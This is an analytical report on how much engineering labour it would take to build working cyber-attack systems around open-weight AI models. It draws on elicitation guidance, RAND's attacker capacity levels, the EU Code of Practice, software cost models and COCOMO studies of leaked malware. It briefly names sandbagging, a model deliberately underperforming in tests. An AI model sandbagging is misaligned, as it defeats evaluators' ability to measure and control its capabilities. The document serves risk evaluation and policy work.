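# Estimating the engineering effort needed to turn open AI models into working attack systems

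## The labour in question and who needs an estimate of it

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its weights, the numerical parameters set by training, are public. Its developer can't monitor what users do with it or take it back. Governments and security researchers worry that attackers will use such models to break into computer systems. The weights can't do this on their own, so somebody has to write software around them, connect that software to tools and machines, and keep fixing the result until it works. In principle, one could measure this labour in person-months, the usual unit of software effort (one person's full-time work for a month). It is an open question whether the methods that software managers use to forecast their own projects can produce a credible estimate.

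### From a model to a system

A language model takes in text and puts out text. On its own it can't run a command, look at the result or keep a record of what happened an hour ago. A scaffold, which some engineers call a harness, is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and the available tools, and the model outputs a command. The scaffold executes the command, adds the result to a running record and sends the record back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or the model uses up its token budget, which is the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt.

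The first part of the labour is writing that software. The second is integration, which means making the model, its scaffold, outside tools and infrastructure work together. The third is testing, which means running the system many times, finding out why it failed and repairing it.

People who have shipped software will suspect that testing takes most of the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave some idea why in its 2024 guidelines for getting the best performance out of a model. Many of the failures METR lists have little to do with the model's ability. For example, the scaffold cuts off the end of the instructions, a time limit stops a run too early, or what the model was working on expires while the model waits in a queue. METR calls these failures "spurious" because a small fix removes them everywhere. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons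 wrongly about a hard technical point or would need tooling that takes a great deal of work to devise. METR also describes "tradeoffs", where a fix is easy for one task but doesn't carry over to others, such as when a browsing tool needs special logic for one website.

These categories require different amounts of labour. A builder has to fix a spurious failure only once, but has to work on a tradeoff again for each new kind of target. A real failure may persist no matter how much labour goes into it. METR had not tested whether failures fall into these groups in practice, and described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

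People who write about AI-enabled attacks often run four quantities together:

- the model's ability, meaning what it can do when it has good support
- the human labour of building that support
- the running cost, mostly the price of computation for each attempt
- the elapsed time, by the calendar

Ten people working for three months do the same amount of labour as one person working for thirty months, but they finish in a tenth of the time. If a headline reported that an AI system got into a test network for fifty dollars, that figure would be the cost of running the system. It would not show whether the engineering took an afternoon or a year.

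The four can partly substitute for one another, which is part of why people confuse them. A stronger model can work with a cruder scaffold, and someone with money for computation can run a mediocre system a hundred times and skip some of the debugging. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites research in which better use of an existing model improved its performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. That figure compares technique with compute and doesn't include hours, so it can't be used to work out how much labour the improvement took.

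This work is called elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model on a particular task. It overlaps heavily with what an attacker would have to do, since both involve prompts, tools, scaffolds and sometimes several copies of a model checking one another. Under-elicitation means doing too little of this work when testing a model, so that its measured ability falls below what a determined user could reach.

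The AI Security Institute regards elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says that methods transfer poorly from one model or task to the next. To address this, it uses a checklist across its work on cyber attacks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. Researchers set a baseline, decide in advance what kind of analysis they will do, and run a pilot study. They fix egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might help. They also write up negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the same experiments. The institute also uses these experiments to represent attackers who differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing budget. The protocol makes experiments easier to compare but doesn't establish how many weeks of elicitation are enough.

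### What counts as working

Suppose a system succeeds in one run out of ten. Its builders can truthfully report that it works, if that means it has done the task once in a test. If runs are independent, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, and thirty give 96 per cent. A team with enough time and computing budget can therefore meet this standard without improving the system.

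Repeated success in a test is a harder standard. Reliability is how often a system succeeds over repeated runs under stated conditions, and it falls sharply on long tasks. If each step of a five-step task succeeds nine times in ten, the whole task succeeds 59 per cent of the time. If each step succeeds only half the time, that figure drops to 3 per cent. Raising reliability therefore means finding the weakest steps one by one, which is the testing labour described above. METR treats very uneven scores on the same task (its example is 0, 9, 1, 2, 0, 8 out of ten) as a warning that something may be wrong with the task, the software or the elicitation, or that a lucky guess can score well.

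Success against a defended target is a third, separate outcome. A tester can reset the simulated network and start over, but an attacker who trips an alarm may lose access, infrastructure and the element of surprise all at once. The labour now includes adapting to an environment that the builders can't inspect beforehand and that may change while they work. There is also more of it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, points out that a single technique is not an operation and that real campaigns typically chain together several, in sequence or in parallel.

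The relevant standard depends on the attacker. A criminal who tries thousands of victims can accept a low success rate, but a state that wants access to one particular network needs a higher one. An estimate of "the labour to build a working system" without a stated standard could therefore be too high or too low by a large factor, even if the arithmetic is correct.

### Evaluators, developers and regulators

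Evaluators need an estimate of this labour to decide when to stop improving the system they build around a model. A team that spends two weeks on that system learns what the model can do with two weeks of support, but an attacker may have six months. METR's stopping rule is based on failures rather than hours. Under it, evaluators should remove every spurious failure, then either address all the major types of failure or address the top five causes and find that new ones keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and METR suggests having another team try, as a check. The rule is sensible, but it depends on the evaluators' own judgment of what is easy, and it doesn't establish that they have worked as hard as the attacker they have in mind.

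Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two bounds an evaluator may want. The first is an upper bound on what a human adversary could get out of a model by fine-tuning it or building a scaffold around it. The second is a bound on what the model itself might do in deployment, when some input brings out dangerous behaviour that testing missed. The two use similar techniques but need different evidence. How much work an attacker would put in matters only for the first. For the second, the evaluator has to rule out such things as sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test.

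To bound what human attackers can do, by contrast, evaluators use a team of testers to stand in for them. The bound holds if the team is at least as capable as the attackers. In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors probably outnumber and outclass the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists. This comparison depends on both labour and skill, so it requires at least a rough estimate of the attackers' labour.

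The problem is worse for developers deciding whether to release weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can repeat the tests as scaffolds improve, and restrict access if the results become alarming. After an open release, it can still repeat the tests but can no longer restrict access. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which in effect goes on working on a released model for years. The developer therefore needs to know how much labour would be needed today and how fast published tools are reducing it. Developers face this decision repeatedly, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months and each new release starts out more capable.

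Regulators also need such an estimate. The European Commission describes the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such providers. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the chapter the clearest statement up to then of how the EU expects these companies to test and secure their models.

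Under Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign undertake to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, for example by fine-tuning and by adapting scaffolds, tools and computing time. At a minimum, they will "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" and match the way they expect people to use the model, including equivalent scaffolds or access to tools. The commitment to match misuse actors is in effect a promise about attacker labour. The Code also lists "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" among the risks under cyber offence, and the labour of building a system is one of those barriers.

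Appendix 3.2 gives no figure for the people, months or money that those misuse actors have. The closest figure is for evaluators. Appendix 3.4 treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and adds that teams should have adequate computing, staff and engineering support, partly so that they can find and fix bugs that would make a model look weaker than it is. The Code leaves the company to judge whether that month of elapsed time matches an attacker's effort, which depends on how many people each side has and how much of its software it already had.

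The judgement now has legal consequences, at least indirectly. The EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce the Act's obligations for these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff. The drafters of the safety chapter had asked for a safety unit of 100. With so few staff, the office will find it hard to redo a company's elicitation itself, so an outside benchmark for how much effort is reasonable would be very useful.

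### The operational capacity scale

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to protect AI companies from theft, provides the closest thing to a shared vocabulary for attackers' resources. It sorts cyber operations into five operational capacity levels, which RAND developed in consultation with experts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions in 2026 with the same figures.

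| Level | Label | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access (insiders have access but far fewer resources) |
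| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The levels are thresholds on a continuum, and each includes the capacities of those below it. The Code draws on the same categories. Its glossary describes "non-state external threats" as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on an operation, which is equivalent to OC3 with the budget in euros. But that definition is for deciding how well a company must guard its systems against intruders, and Appendix 3.2 does not apply it to people who download a model and misuse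 it.

The table's columns are separate rough markers of scale and should not be converted into one another. Read as labour estimates, they give 1,200 person-months for an OC4 operation and, if "several months" means three to six, 30 to 60 for an OC3 operation. Dividing the budgets by those figures gives OC3 roughly $17,000 to $33,000 per person-month but OC4, despite its state backing, only about $8,300. The columns also cover a whole operation, of which building software is only a part.

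Another difficulty is that RAND defines each level by comparison. An OC3 operation is one "roughly less capable than or comparable to" what those ten professionals could manage. The people in the table are a benchmark for capacity and need not exist. If AI gave a lone attacker enough uplift (the increase in an attacker's capability due to AI), that person could mount an OC3 operation with much less than the labour listed for OC3. An evaluator would want to know how much less, but the scale has no way to express this.

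### Why attacker labour stays out of sight

Some software companies share their budgets and staffing records with researchers, but attackers have strong reasons not to. RAND notes that publicly known attacks are only a subset of those that happen, and that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would underestimate how feasible and frequent advanced techniques are. It is harder to tell whether such an analysis would underestimate or overestimate labour, because the attackers who get caught may have cut corners, or may have been clumsy and taken longer than necessary.

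Even a full view of one operation would not settle how much labour to attribute to it, because attackers reuse what they build. RAND separates the marginal cost of an attack, given everything the attacker already has, from the end-to-end cost, which includes developing the capability. For states with large infrastructure, the marginal cost is much lower. Similarly, a group that copies a scaffold does almost none of the work that went into writing it, yet the code on the victim's machine might look the same whichever group carried out the attack. RAND's experts also disagreed more about the feasibility of attacks by OC4 and OC5 actors, for which direct evidence is scarcest, than about attacks by OC1 to OC3 actors.

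Outsiders can sometimes examine the finished program and count its lines. Cost models such as COCOMO can estimate the effort in person-months from little more than that count.

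## How software effort is estimated and how often the estimates are wrong

Software managers mainly forecast effort by putting a program's size into a formula, asking people who have done similar work, or looking up how much effort similar projects took. Moløkken and Jørgensen found in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* that most use the second method, expert judgement. Researchers have applied one of the formulas, COCOMO, to malware because it doesn't need the cooperation of the people who wrote the program.

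### The COCOMO formulas

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, published COCOMO in 1981. The simplest version, basic COCOMO, starts from the number of lines of source code in thousands (KLOC) and has three equations:

- effort in person-months: E = a(KLOC)^b
- duration in calendar months: D = cE^d
- average team size: P = E/D

The constants vary with the type of project. For a small, experienced team, a is 2.4, b is 1.05, c is 2.5 and d is 0.38.

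A stock-control tool for a chain of shops might have 10,000 lines of code, or 10 thousand-line units. Raising 10 to the power of 1.05 gives about 11.2, and multiplying that by 2.4 gives an effort of 27 person-months. Raising 27 to the power of 0.38 and multiplying by 2.5 gives a duration of just under 9 months. Dividing effort by duration gives a team of three.

Because b is slightly above 1, effort grows a little faster than size. A program of 20,000 lines would take 56 person-months, slightly more than twice the effort for a program half that size. The usual explanation, that bigger programs have more parts to fit together and bigger teams have more to coordinate, is reasonable, but the evidence for it is poor. Jørgensen (2014), in *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, wrote that researchers don't know whether productivity falls as projects grow, which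 would put b above 1, or rises, which would put it below 1. Practitioners typically believe that it falls, most empirical studies suggest that it rises, and the answer seems to depend on how the researcher does the analysis.

*Measuring Woody* (Amor, Robles and González-Barahona, 2004) applied the same constants to Debian 3.0, a free operating system with about 105 million lines of code. Treating each software package as a separate project gave roughly 322,000 person-months, while treating the same code as one program would have given about 448,000. The paper presents its result only as an order of magnitude, because COCOMO was built around conventional proprietary development, whereas free-software developers reuse one another's code, release new versions continuously, and receive bug reports and fixes from strangers. Attackers who copy a published scaffold also depart from the conventional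 model.

The constants go back to a budgeting problem, which Menzies, Yang and colleagues (2016) recount in *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation*. In 1976 a general manager at the American contractor TRW told Boehm that he had just signed several proposals with software budgets of over $50 million each. Nobody could tell him why the price was $50 million rather than $30 million or $100 million. Boehm and his colleagues built an internal model from expert meetings, company records and earlier research. Its estimates came within 30 per cent of the actual figure for 19 of 20 well-documented projects. Boehm then collected more data, partly from TRW and partly through courses on software engineering, until he had 63 projects he could publish, all from between 1970 and 1980.

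COCOMO II followed in 2000, after Boehm set up a consortium of users and gathered data on 161 projects. It combines the line count with 22 ratings of factors such as the programmers' ability, the reliability the product needs, and whether the team has built this kind of software before. With every rating at its middle value, COCOMO II gives about 37 person-months for the 10,000-line program. The estimate falls to under 2 person-months with every rating at its most favourable, and rises to about 2,600 with every rating at its least favourable. No real project sits at either extreme, but the range gives an idea of how much a line count leaves out.

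Menzies and colleagues tested whether four decades of research had produced anything better than COCOMO II. They took four sets of finished projects, 265 in all, and had each method predict the effort of one project at a time without seeing the actual figure. The other methods included regression trees, methods that look for the most similar past project, and newer techniques that clean and cluster the data first. None ranked above COCOMO II on any of the four sets, although a few tied with it. The researchers scored errors on a scale where 100 is as bad as picking a past project at random. COCOMO II's median error was around 3 on Boehm's original projects, but this makes the model look better than it is, because those projects had helped to shape it. The median error was between 12 and 15 on two later sets, and in the mid-thirties on the most recent set, of 17 NASA projects.

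Boehm co-wrote the paper, so this wasn't a disinterested test, but three of the four data sets are public and anyone can rerun it on those. The more serious limitation here is that the test used COCOMO II with all its ratings. Methods that used only line counts ranked worse on three of the four sets. An outsider with a copy of an attacker's program is largely limited to such methods, because someone who doesn't know the team can count lines but can't rate its cohesion.

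### Why the size has to come first

COCOMO's input is the size of the finished program, which isn't known until the program is written. The tests of COCOMO II used each project's recorded size, but a manager planning a new project has to guess the number of lines, and any error in the guess carries over into the effort estimate. If the stock-control tool might run to anywhere between 5,000 and 20,000 lines, basic COCOMO gives an estimate of between 13 and 56 person-months.

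Such guesses are usually bad. Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024) calls them "very inaccurate" and adds that developers write different numbers of lines to do the same job. It also dismisses COCOMO as overfitted to a tiny data set. That criticism seems too strong for COCOMO II, because its settings from 2000 held up well on later projects, but it is more justified for basic COCOMO. Counting something other than lines doesn't solve the problem. Jørgensen found that none of the proposed measures of size and complexity is very good for estimating effort.

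An evaluator can't begin with COCOMO when estimating how much labour a future attack system would need, because there is no program to count and the evaluator knows less than the builders about what it will contain. The formula becomes usable once the evaluator has a finished program, but the line count can still make the estimate too high or too low. The count includes code the builders copied, and leaves out code they discarded and time they spent testing, such as a week that ended in a three-line fix. COCOMO's constants allow for an average amount of such work on the projects Boehm studied. A scaffold may well be a short program that needed a great deal of testing, in which case a formula based on its length would underestimate the effort.

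### How far off the estimates usually are

Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed surveys of software projects and found that 60 to 80 per cent of projects took more effort or time than planned, with an average overrun of 30 to 40 per cent. The Standish Group, a consultancy, had reported an average of 89 per cent in its *Chaos Report*. Jørgensen later suggested that the consultancy's early samples contained too many problem projects. In a 2014 review, he put the average overrun at around 30 per cent and found little sign of improvement since the 1980s. He also judged that formulas were less accurate than experts on average, but he recommended combining the two because the average of several independent estimates tends to be more accurate than most of the individual ones.

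A good part of the overrun comes from the way clients buy software. When companies compete on price, the one that underestimates the work most is the most likely to win, and its project then overruns. Jørgensen found no such tendency in software that companies develop for themselves, where estimates may even be too high. Nobody bids to build an attacker's system at the price an evaluator has estimated, so competitive bidding doesn't bias estimates of attackers' effort. Other incentives might, because a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a high estimate of the labour needed for misuse, and a company that sells defences has a reason to prefer a low one.

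Some overruns reflect a misunderstanding of what the estimate meant. For *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen paid 42 software companies to estimate the same two systems and asked how likely the work was to exceed their estimates. For the more complex system, 36 per cent of the companies put that chance above 80 per cent, which means their estimates assumed that almost nothing would go wrong. Another 13 per cent had given a figure they expected to stay within. Only six of the 42 explained enough for a reader to tell which kind of estimate they had given. When Jørgensen asked 423 developers what their estimates meant, 37 per cent said they assumed no problems or no major ones, and 5 per cent said they meant a figure they were equally likely to exceed or to stay under. More than a fifth found it hard to say what they meant or chose none of the definitions offered.

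This confusion applies equally to estimates of attackers' effort, where it has worse consequences. Project managers fear underestimating the work, so they add a margin for safety. An evaluator who adds the same margin to an attacker's labour makes the attack look harder than it is. The evaluator may most need to know how quickly a capable team could finish if things went well, a figure that careful managers learn to leave out of budgets.

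Estimators are also overconfident. When they give a range that should contain the true effort nine times in ten, it is systematically too narrow. Jørgensen recommends basing the range on the company's record of past errors instead. If its projects have usually come in between 20 per cent under and 80 per cent over their estimates, the next range should be about that wide. An outsider estimating attackers' effort has no such record. There is little reason to think that experts on cyber attacks set better ranges than programmers do, and these experts get far less feedback.

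### Optimism and anchors

People commonly expect to finish a task sooner than they do, even when they know that similar past tasks took longer. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. *Backward planning*, a study of ways to correct it, notes that researchers have found the bias in personal, academic and work-related tasks. This does not by itself show that estimates of attackers' projects are also too low and should be corrected upwards.

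The evidence is against automatically correcting an analyst's estimate for optimism. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimate their own completion times but not other people's. They attributed this to people concentrating on the plan when predicting their own work and finding reasons why past delays don't count. In later experiments, people tended to disregard pessimistic scenarios when predicting their own completion times but considered them when predicting someone else's. An analyst estimating a criminal group's project is predicting someone else's work, so the estimate may not be optimistic at all.

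This optimism can still bias an estimate in two ways. Evaluators often have no better method than to ask how long their own team would need, which makes the answer a prediction about their own work. And if investigators find a schedule that the attackers drew up for themselves, it is likely to have the same bias as anyone else's schedule.

Anchoring is harder to escape. It happens when a number people see before making an estimate pulls their estimate towards it, whether or not the number is relevant. Science Norway described experiments in which the researcher Løhre asked 381 professional developers to estimate various tasks. One group first had to say whether a web-based library search system would take less than ten hours. They then estimated 30 hours, so they had rejected the suggestion, but it still lowered their estimate.

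Warning people about biases in judgement helps somewhat. In *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen gave some professionals a workshop on these biases, then exposed both attendees and non-attendees to high or low anchors. The anchors moved estimates by about 1.2 standard deviations among non-attendees, a very large effect, and by about 0.7 among attendees, which is still substantial. The workshop mostly helped people resist the high anchor, so low anchors remained a problem.

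Laboratory experiments may overstate how much misleading information affects estimates when a company's money is at stake. To find out, Jørgensen and his colleague Stein Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects and gave some of them specifications with misleading information (reviewed in Aranda, 2011, *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*). The effects were much smaller than in the laboratory. Companies with a day to spend on a detailed specification can reach an estimate at least partly independently of any hint.

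That reassurance is weaker for estimates of attackers' effort, because nobody has a specification to work from. Anchoring affects estimates of other people's projects as well as one's own, and this field is full of memorable round numbers, such as the ten professionals and $1 million in RAND's third level, the 20 business days in the European Code, and the latest news report of what an AI attack costs. Analysts who have read these numbers can't simply forget them. Jørgensen advises companies to keep such figures from the people making the estimate and to collect estimates independently before anyone compares them.

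### Reference classes and the long tail of overruns

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story about a team, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members wrote down how long they expected to need, and their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then somebody asked the team's expert on curriculum design how similar teams had fared. He realised that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. He had already known this but hadn't used it in his own estimate. The team carried on and finished after eight years.

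Kahneman and Amos Tversky called reasoning from the details of a project the inside view, and reasoning from the results of similar projects the outside view. Reference class forecasting is a formal version of the outside view. The forecaster picks a class of finished projects broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable to the new one, works out the spread of their results, and places the new project within that spread. Britain's transport ministry and Treasury adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. Flyvbjerg argues that it avoids both honest optimism and deliberate underestimation, because the forecaster doesn't have to imagine how the work will go.

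Reference class forecasting suits an outsider in principle, because it doesn't require knowledge of the attacker's plans, but a suitable class is hard to find. Flyvbjerg concedes that finding one is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies. AI attack systems are among these, and few finished ones have a reliable record of the labour involved. Using whatever comparison is available is also risky. Jørgensen, in *Relative Estimation of Software Development Effort*, found that estimating one task by comparison with another can distort people's sense of how similar the two are and produce over-optimistic figures. A class of known attacks would also leave out the teams that gave up, which were 40 per cent of the total in Kahneman's story.

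Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected data on 5,392 ordinary IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, and had both an estimate and a final cost for 4,677 of them. About half the sample came from US government agencies through freedom of information requests, and the rest came from companies. The median project cost almost exactly what its managers had estimated, but the mean was 1.8 times the estimate because a minority of projects had very large overruns. In the worst case, a small customisation budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

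The researchers found that when projects at least double their budget, the overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. On their fitted curve, about one in eight of these projects will exceed its budget tenfold, and the actual overruns beyond that point were worse than the curve predicts. The tail looked much the same for small, medium and large projects, so tiny projects with careless budgets don't account for all of it. The sample probably understates the problem, since it contains no cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 companies that the researchers approached agreed to take part.

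Most of these figures are for cost. Only 158 of the projects had data on effort, which is what this report estimates, and 962 had data on schedule. Both showed the same kind of tail, though 158 projects is a small sample for studying rare events.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that overruns follow a power law because of chain reactions between interdependent components. They simulated projects with 300 components, let one component overrun at random and passed the overrun on to everything connected to it. Over 5,000 runs, the simulated overruns also followed a power law. The simulation shows only that chain reactions could produce such a tail, because the researchers built in two very highly connected components and allowed the first overrun to be as large as 280 times the planned cost. The mechanism is still plausible for attack systems, since a change in the model, the scaffold or one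 of the tools can break the rest.

Extreme overruns come from the projects themselves rather than, like optimism, from the person estimating them, so an outsider should expect them in attackers' projects too. Average attacker labour would then be a poor guide, because a few extreme overruns would dominate the average. These overruns matter less to an evaluator than they would to a manager, because an attacker can abandon a project that is going badly, and the public is at risk from the teams that finish.

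### Software written with AI

All the overrun statistics above come from projects whose code was written by people. Evidence on projects written mostly by AI is only starting to appear, and the most detailed case is small. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (Neves, Gama and Garcia, 2026) describes how six students in Brazil spent a term building an assistant that helps programmers navigate unfamiliar code. The assistant had about 21,000 lines of code, excluding tests. The students logged 35.2 hours of work and afterwards estimated that professionals without AI would have needed 329 hours.

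The researchers first reported that the project had cost 19.4 times less than it would have without AI. They later found two mistakes, both of which had exaggerated the advantage of AI. They had priced the AI by the amount of text it processed, although the students had paid a flat subscription, and they had valued the professionals' hours at the wages of richer regions. Correcting these mistakes lowered the ratio to 9.9. The new ratio still depends on the students' own guess about how much work the project would have taken without AI. The logged hours also look low, at under six per student for a whole term.

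Basic COCOMO estimates 59 person-months for 21,000 lines. At the 152 hours per month that COCOMO II uses, that is about 8,900 hours, or 27 times the students' estimate for professionals without AI and about 250 times the hours they logged. Part of the gap must come from students overstating their own productivity and from the figures covering different work, since Boehm's projects included management and testing to a commercial standard. But bad record-keeping can't plausibly explain the difference between 35 hours and 8,900. When a model can write thousands of lines in an afternoon, an outsider can infer very little from the number of lines about how long people worked.

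*ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026) proposes a replacement that adds up the costs of running the model, people's time for supervision and correction, and infrastructure. It also allows for rejected work and for the growing amount of text that a model has to reread as a project goes on. These costs are hard to estimate because they vary so much. El-Ramly cites research in which the same model, given the same task twice, used up to 30 times as much text in one run as in the other. El-Ramly gives no values for the formula's constants and has not tested the proposal on a real project, so for now it only lists what a formula would need to contain.

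Experts can still estimate effort, but AI seems to distort their estimates too. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a METR trial, programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they expected AI to speed them up and it slowed them down. Two experiments on much shorter tasks found a similar error. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) expected AI to save them 56 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved less than 8. Those in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) predicted their unaided times well, but with AI they took almost a minute longer than predicted. The tasks in these two experiments lasted only a minute or two, so the results are at most suggestive for software projects.

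AI agents, by contrast, tend to overestimate how long their own work will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent models to forecast their running time, not human labour, on 222 tasks, including programming and research, and then timed them. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the forecasts were too high, and the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of between 2.6 and 3.8. In a preliminary study, the researchers also asked two models how long a skilled professional would need, and the answers were three to four times longer than the models' forecasts for themselves. An evaluator who asks a chatbot how long an attacker would take could therefore get very different answers depending on whether the chatbot gives an estimate for a person or for an AI agent.

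## Three studies that applied a cost model to malware source code

Attackers rarely publish their code, but some malware (software written to damage, spy on or take over other people's machines) leaks, and some malware writers post their code publicly. Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018), in *The MalSource Dataset*, counted the lines of code in 456 malware programs and used the COCOMO cost model to estimate the effort behind them. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) did the same for 6,032 programs in *MASCOT*. Vouvoutsis, Patsakis and Casino (2026) did so for 463 in *Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers*. The average estimated effort per program ranges from about half a person-month in the latest study to almost 20 person-months in the earliest collection.

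### What the formula gives

| | Calleja and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Vouvoutsis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 456, from 428 families | 6,032, all for Windows | 463 of 658 leaked projects |
| Origin | Virus archives, GitHub, hackers' magazines, forums and file-sharing networks | GitHub | VX-Underground, an online malware archive |
| Period | 1975–2016 | 2000–2025, mostly from 2014 on | Not stated |
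| COCOMO version | Basic, small experienced team | Not named, but apparently the same | Basic, small experienced team |
| Effort in person-months | Mean 19.37 | Mean 17.47 | Median 0.40, mean 0.47, range 0.003 to 2.53 |
| Duration | Mean 4.38 months | Mean 3.61 months | About 1.8 months at the median effort |
| Team size | Mean 1.41 people | Mean 1.11 people | Median between 0.16 and 0.32 people |

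Effort, duration and team size all come from the line count, so they are one measurement in three different units.

Calleja and colleagues spent two years collecting the source code of 516 malware programs. They tried to compile and run each one, and dropped the 11.6 per cent that were fakes or that they couldn't test. The cost model estimates about one person-month of effort for most programs from the 1990s, 10 to 20 by the mid-2000s, and hundreds for a few of the latest programs. Estimated duration rises from two or three months in the 1990s to between seven and ten in the late 2000s. The estimated team grows from less than one full-time person to three or four for some programs.

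Individual programs vary far more than this trend suggests. SpyNet, from 2014, has 179,682 lines of code, which the formula converts to 559 person-months, or 20 people working for almost 28 months. Zeus, a banking trojan from 2007, has 61,752 lines and an estimate of 182 person-months, compared with 135 for Snort, a widely used open-source security tool. Dexter and Alina, which targeted shops' payment terminals in 2012 and 2013, have only about 3,000 lines each, equivalent to seven or eight person-months.

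The paper describes effort as growing roughly tenfold per decade and also as doubling every 6.5 years. These can't both be right, because doubling every 6.5 years is less than threefold growth in a decade. The programs clearly got bigger, but the growth rate is too uncertain to extrapolate.

The table's averages for this collection come from Li and colleagues, who compared the collection with their own. Few of the programs are near the average of 19 person-months, because a handful of very large ones raise it. By the formula, four of the 456 programs (SpyNet, Zeus, KINS and Pony2) account for about a seventh of the total effort.

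Li and colleagues don't name the version of COCOMO they used, but the exponent in their duration formula, 0.38, belongs to the version for small, experienced teams. The version for mid-sized teams would also give an average of at least 21 person-months for programs of this size, which is more than they report.

They conclude from a graph of yearly figures that development costs have risen over time, but they also conclude from the averages that modern malware costs less to develop than older malware. They suggest that scripting languages and ready-made packages have made programs shorter. The second conclusion rests on a 10 per cent difference between two collections that different teams assembled in different ways. A few very large programs could account for the whole difference.

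### Why the 2026 figures are so low

Vouvoutsis and colleagues used the same constants as the 2018 study, so the difference in estimates must come from the line counts. Their highest estimate, 2.53 person-months, corresponds to a program of about 1,050 lines, and their lowest corresponds to about two lines. The average program in the 2018 collection had 6,567 lines.

One reason is that they removed statistical outliers before analysing their measurements. Because program sizes are very uneven, this kind of filter mostly removes big programs. Their measuring tool also couldn't read some languages, including C# and Go, so they measured only 463 of the 658 projects.

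The other likely reason is that the figures describe the average file in each project rather than the whole project. The median malware project is reported to have 183.33 lines and 3.13 functions. A median of whole numbers is either whole or ends in .5, so the values must already have been averages. The figures for harmless software also look too low for whole programs. The study gives a median of about 260 lines for the hundred most popular Python packages, and about 306 for a group of security projects that includes large, well-known tools such as nmap.

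Zeus has 61,752 lines of code in 249 files, an average of 248 lines per file. Using that average in the formula instead of the total would reduce the estimate for Zeus from 182 person-months to 0.56. The same change would reduce the estimate for SpyNet from 559 person-months to 1.3. Both results would be well within the 2026 study's range.

Vouvoutsis and colleagues don't say that they averaged over files, so this is an inference. They take the low figures as a sign that malware is compact and quick to write, which may be true of many samples. But if they did average over files, the range of 0.003 to 2.53 person-months doesn't estimate the effort needed to build a whole piece of malware, so it doesn't support the claim that attackers need only a few weeks.

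The study also shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of cost model. The researchers applied a second established model, SLIM, to the same measurements. Even with the schedule compressed to a single month, SLIM's median estimate was less than 0.02 person-months, or about three hours of work. COCOMO's median was 0.40 person-months, or about 60 hours, roughly 20 times as high.

### Whether the 2018 estimates are a lower bound

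Calleja and colleagues assumed that a small, experienced team wrote each program, which they thought realistic for most malware. They describe their results as an estimated lower bound on development cost because COCOMO's constants are lowest for such teams.

This estimate is a lower bound only among the versions of basic COCOMO. The actual effort can be much lower, even when a team writes every line itself, because COCOMO II gives far smaller estimates when its ratings are favourable.

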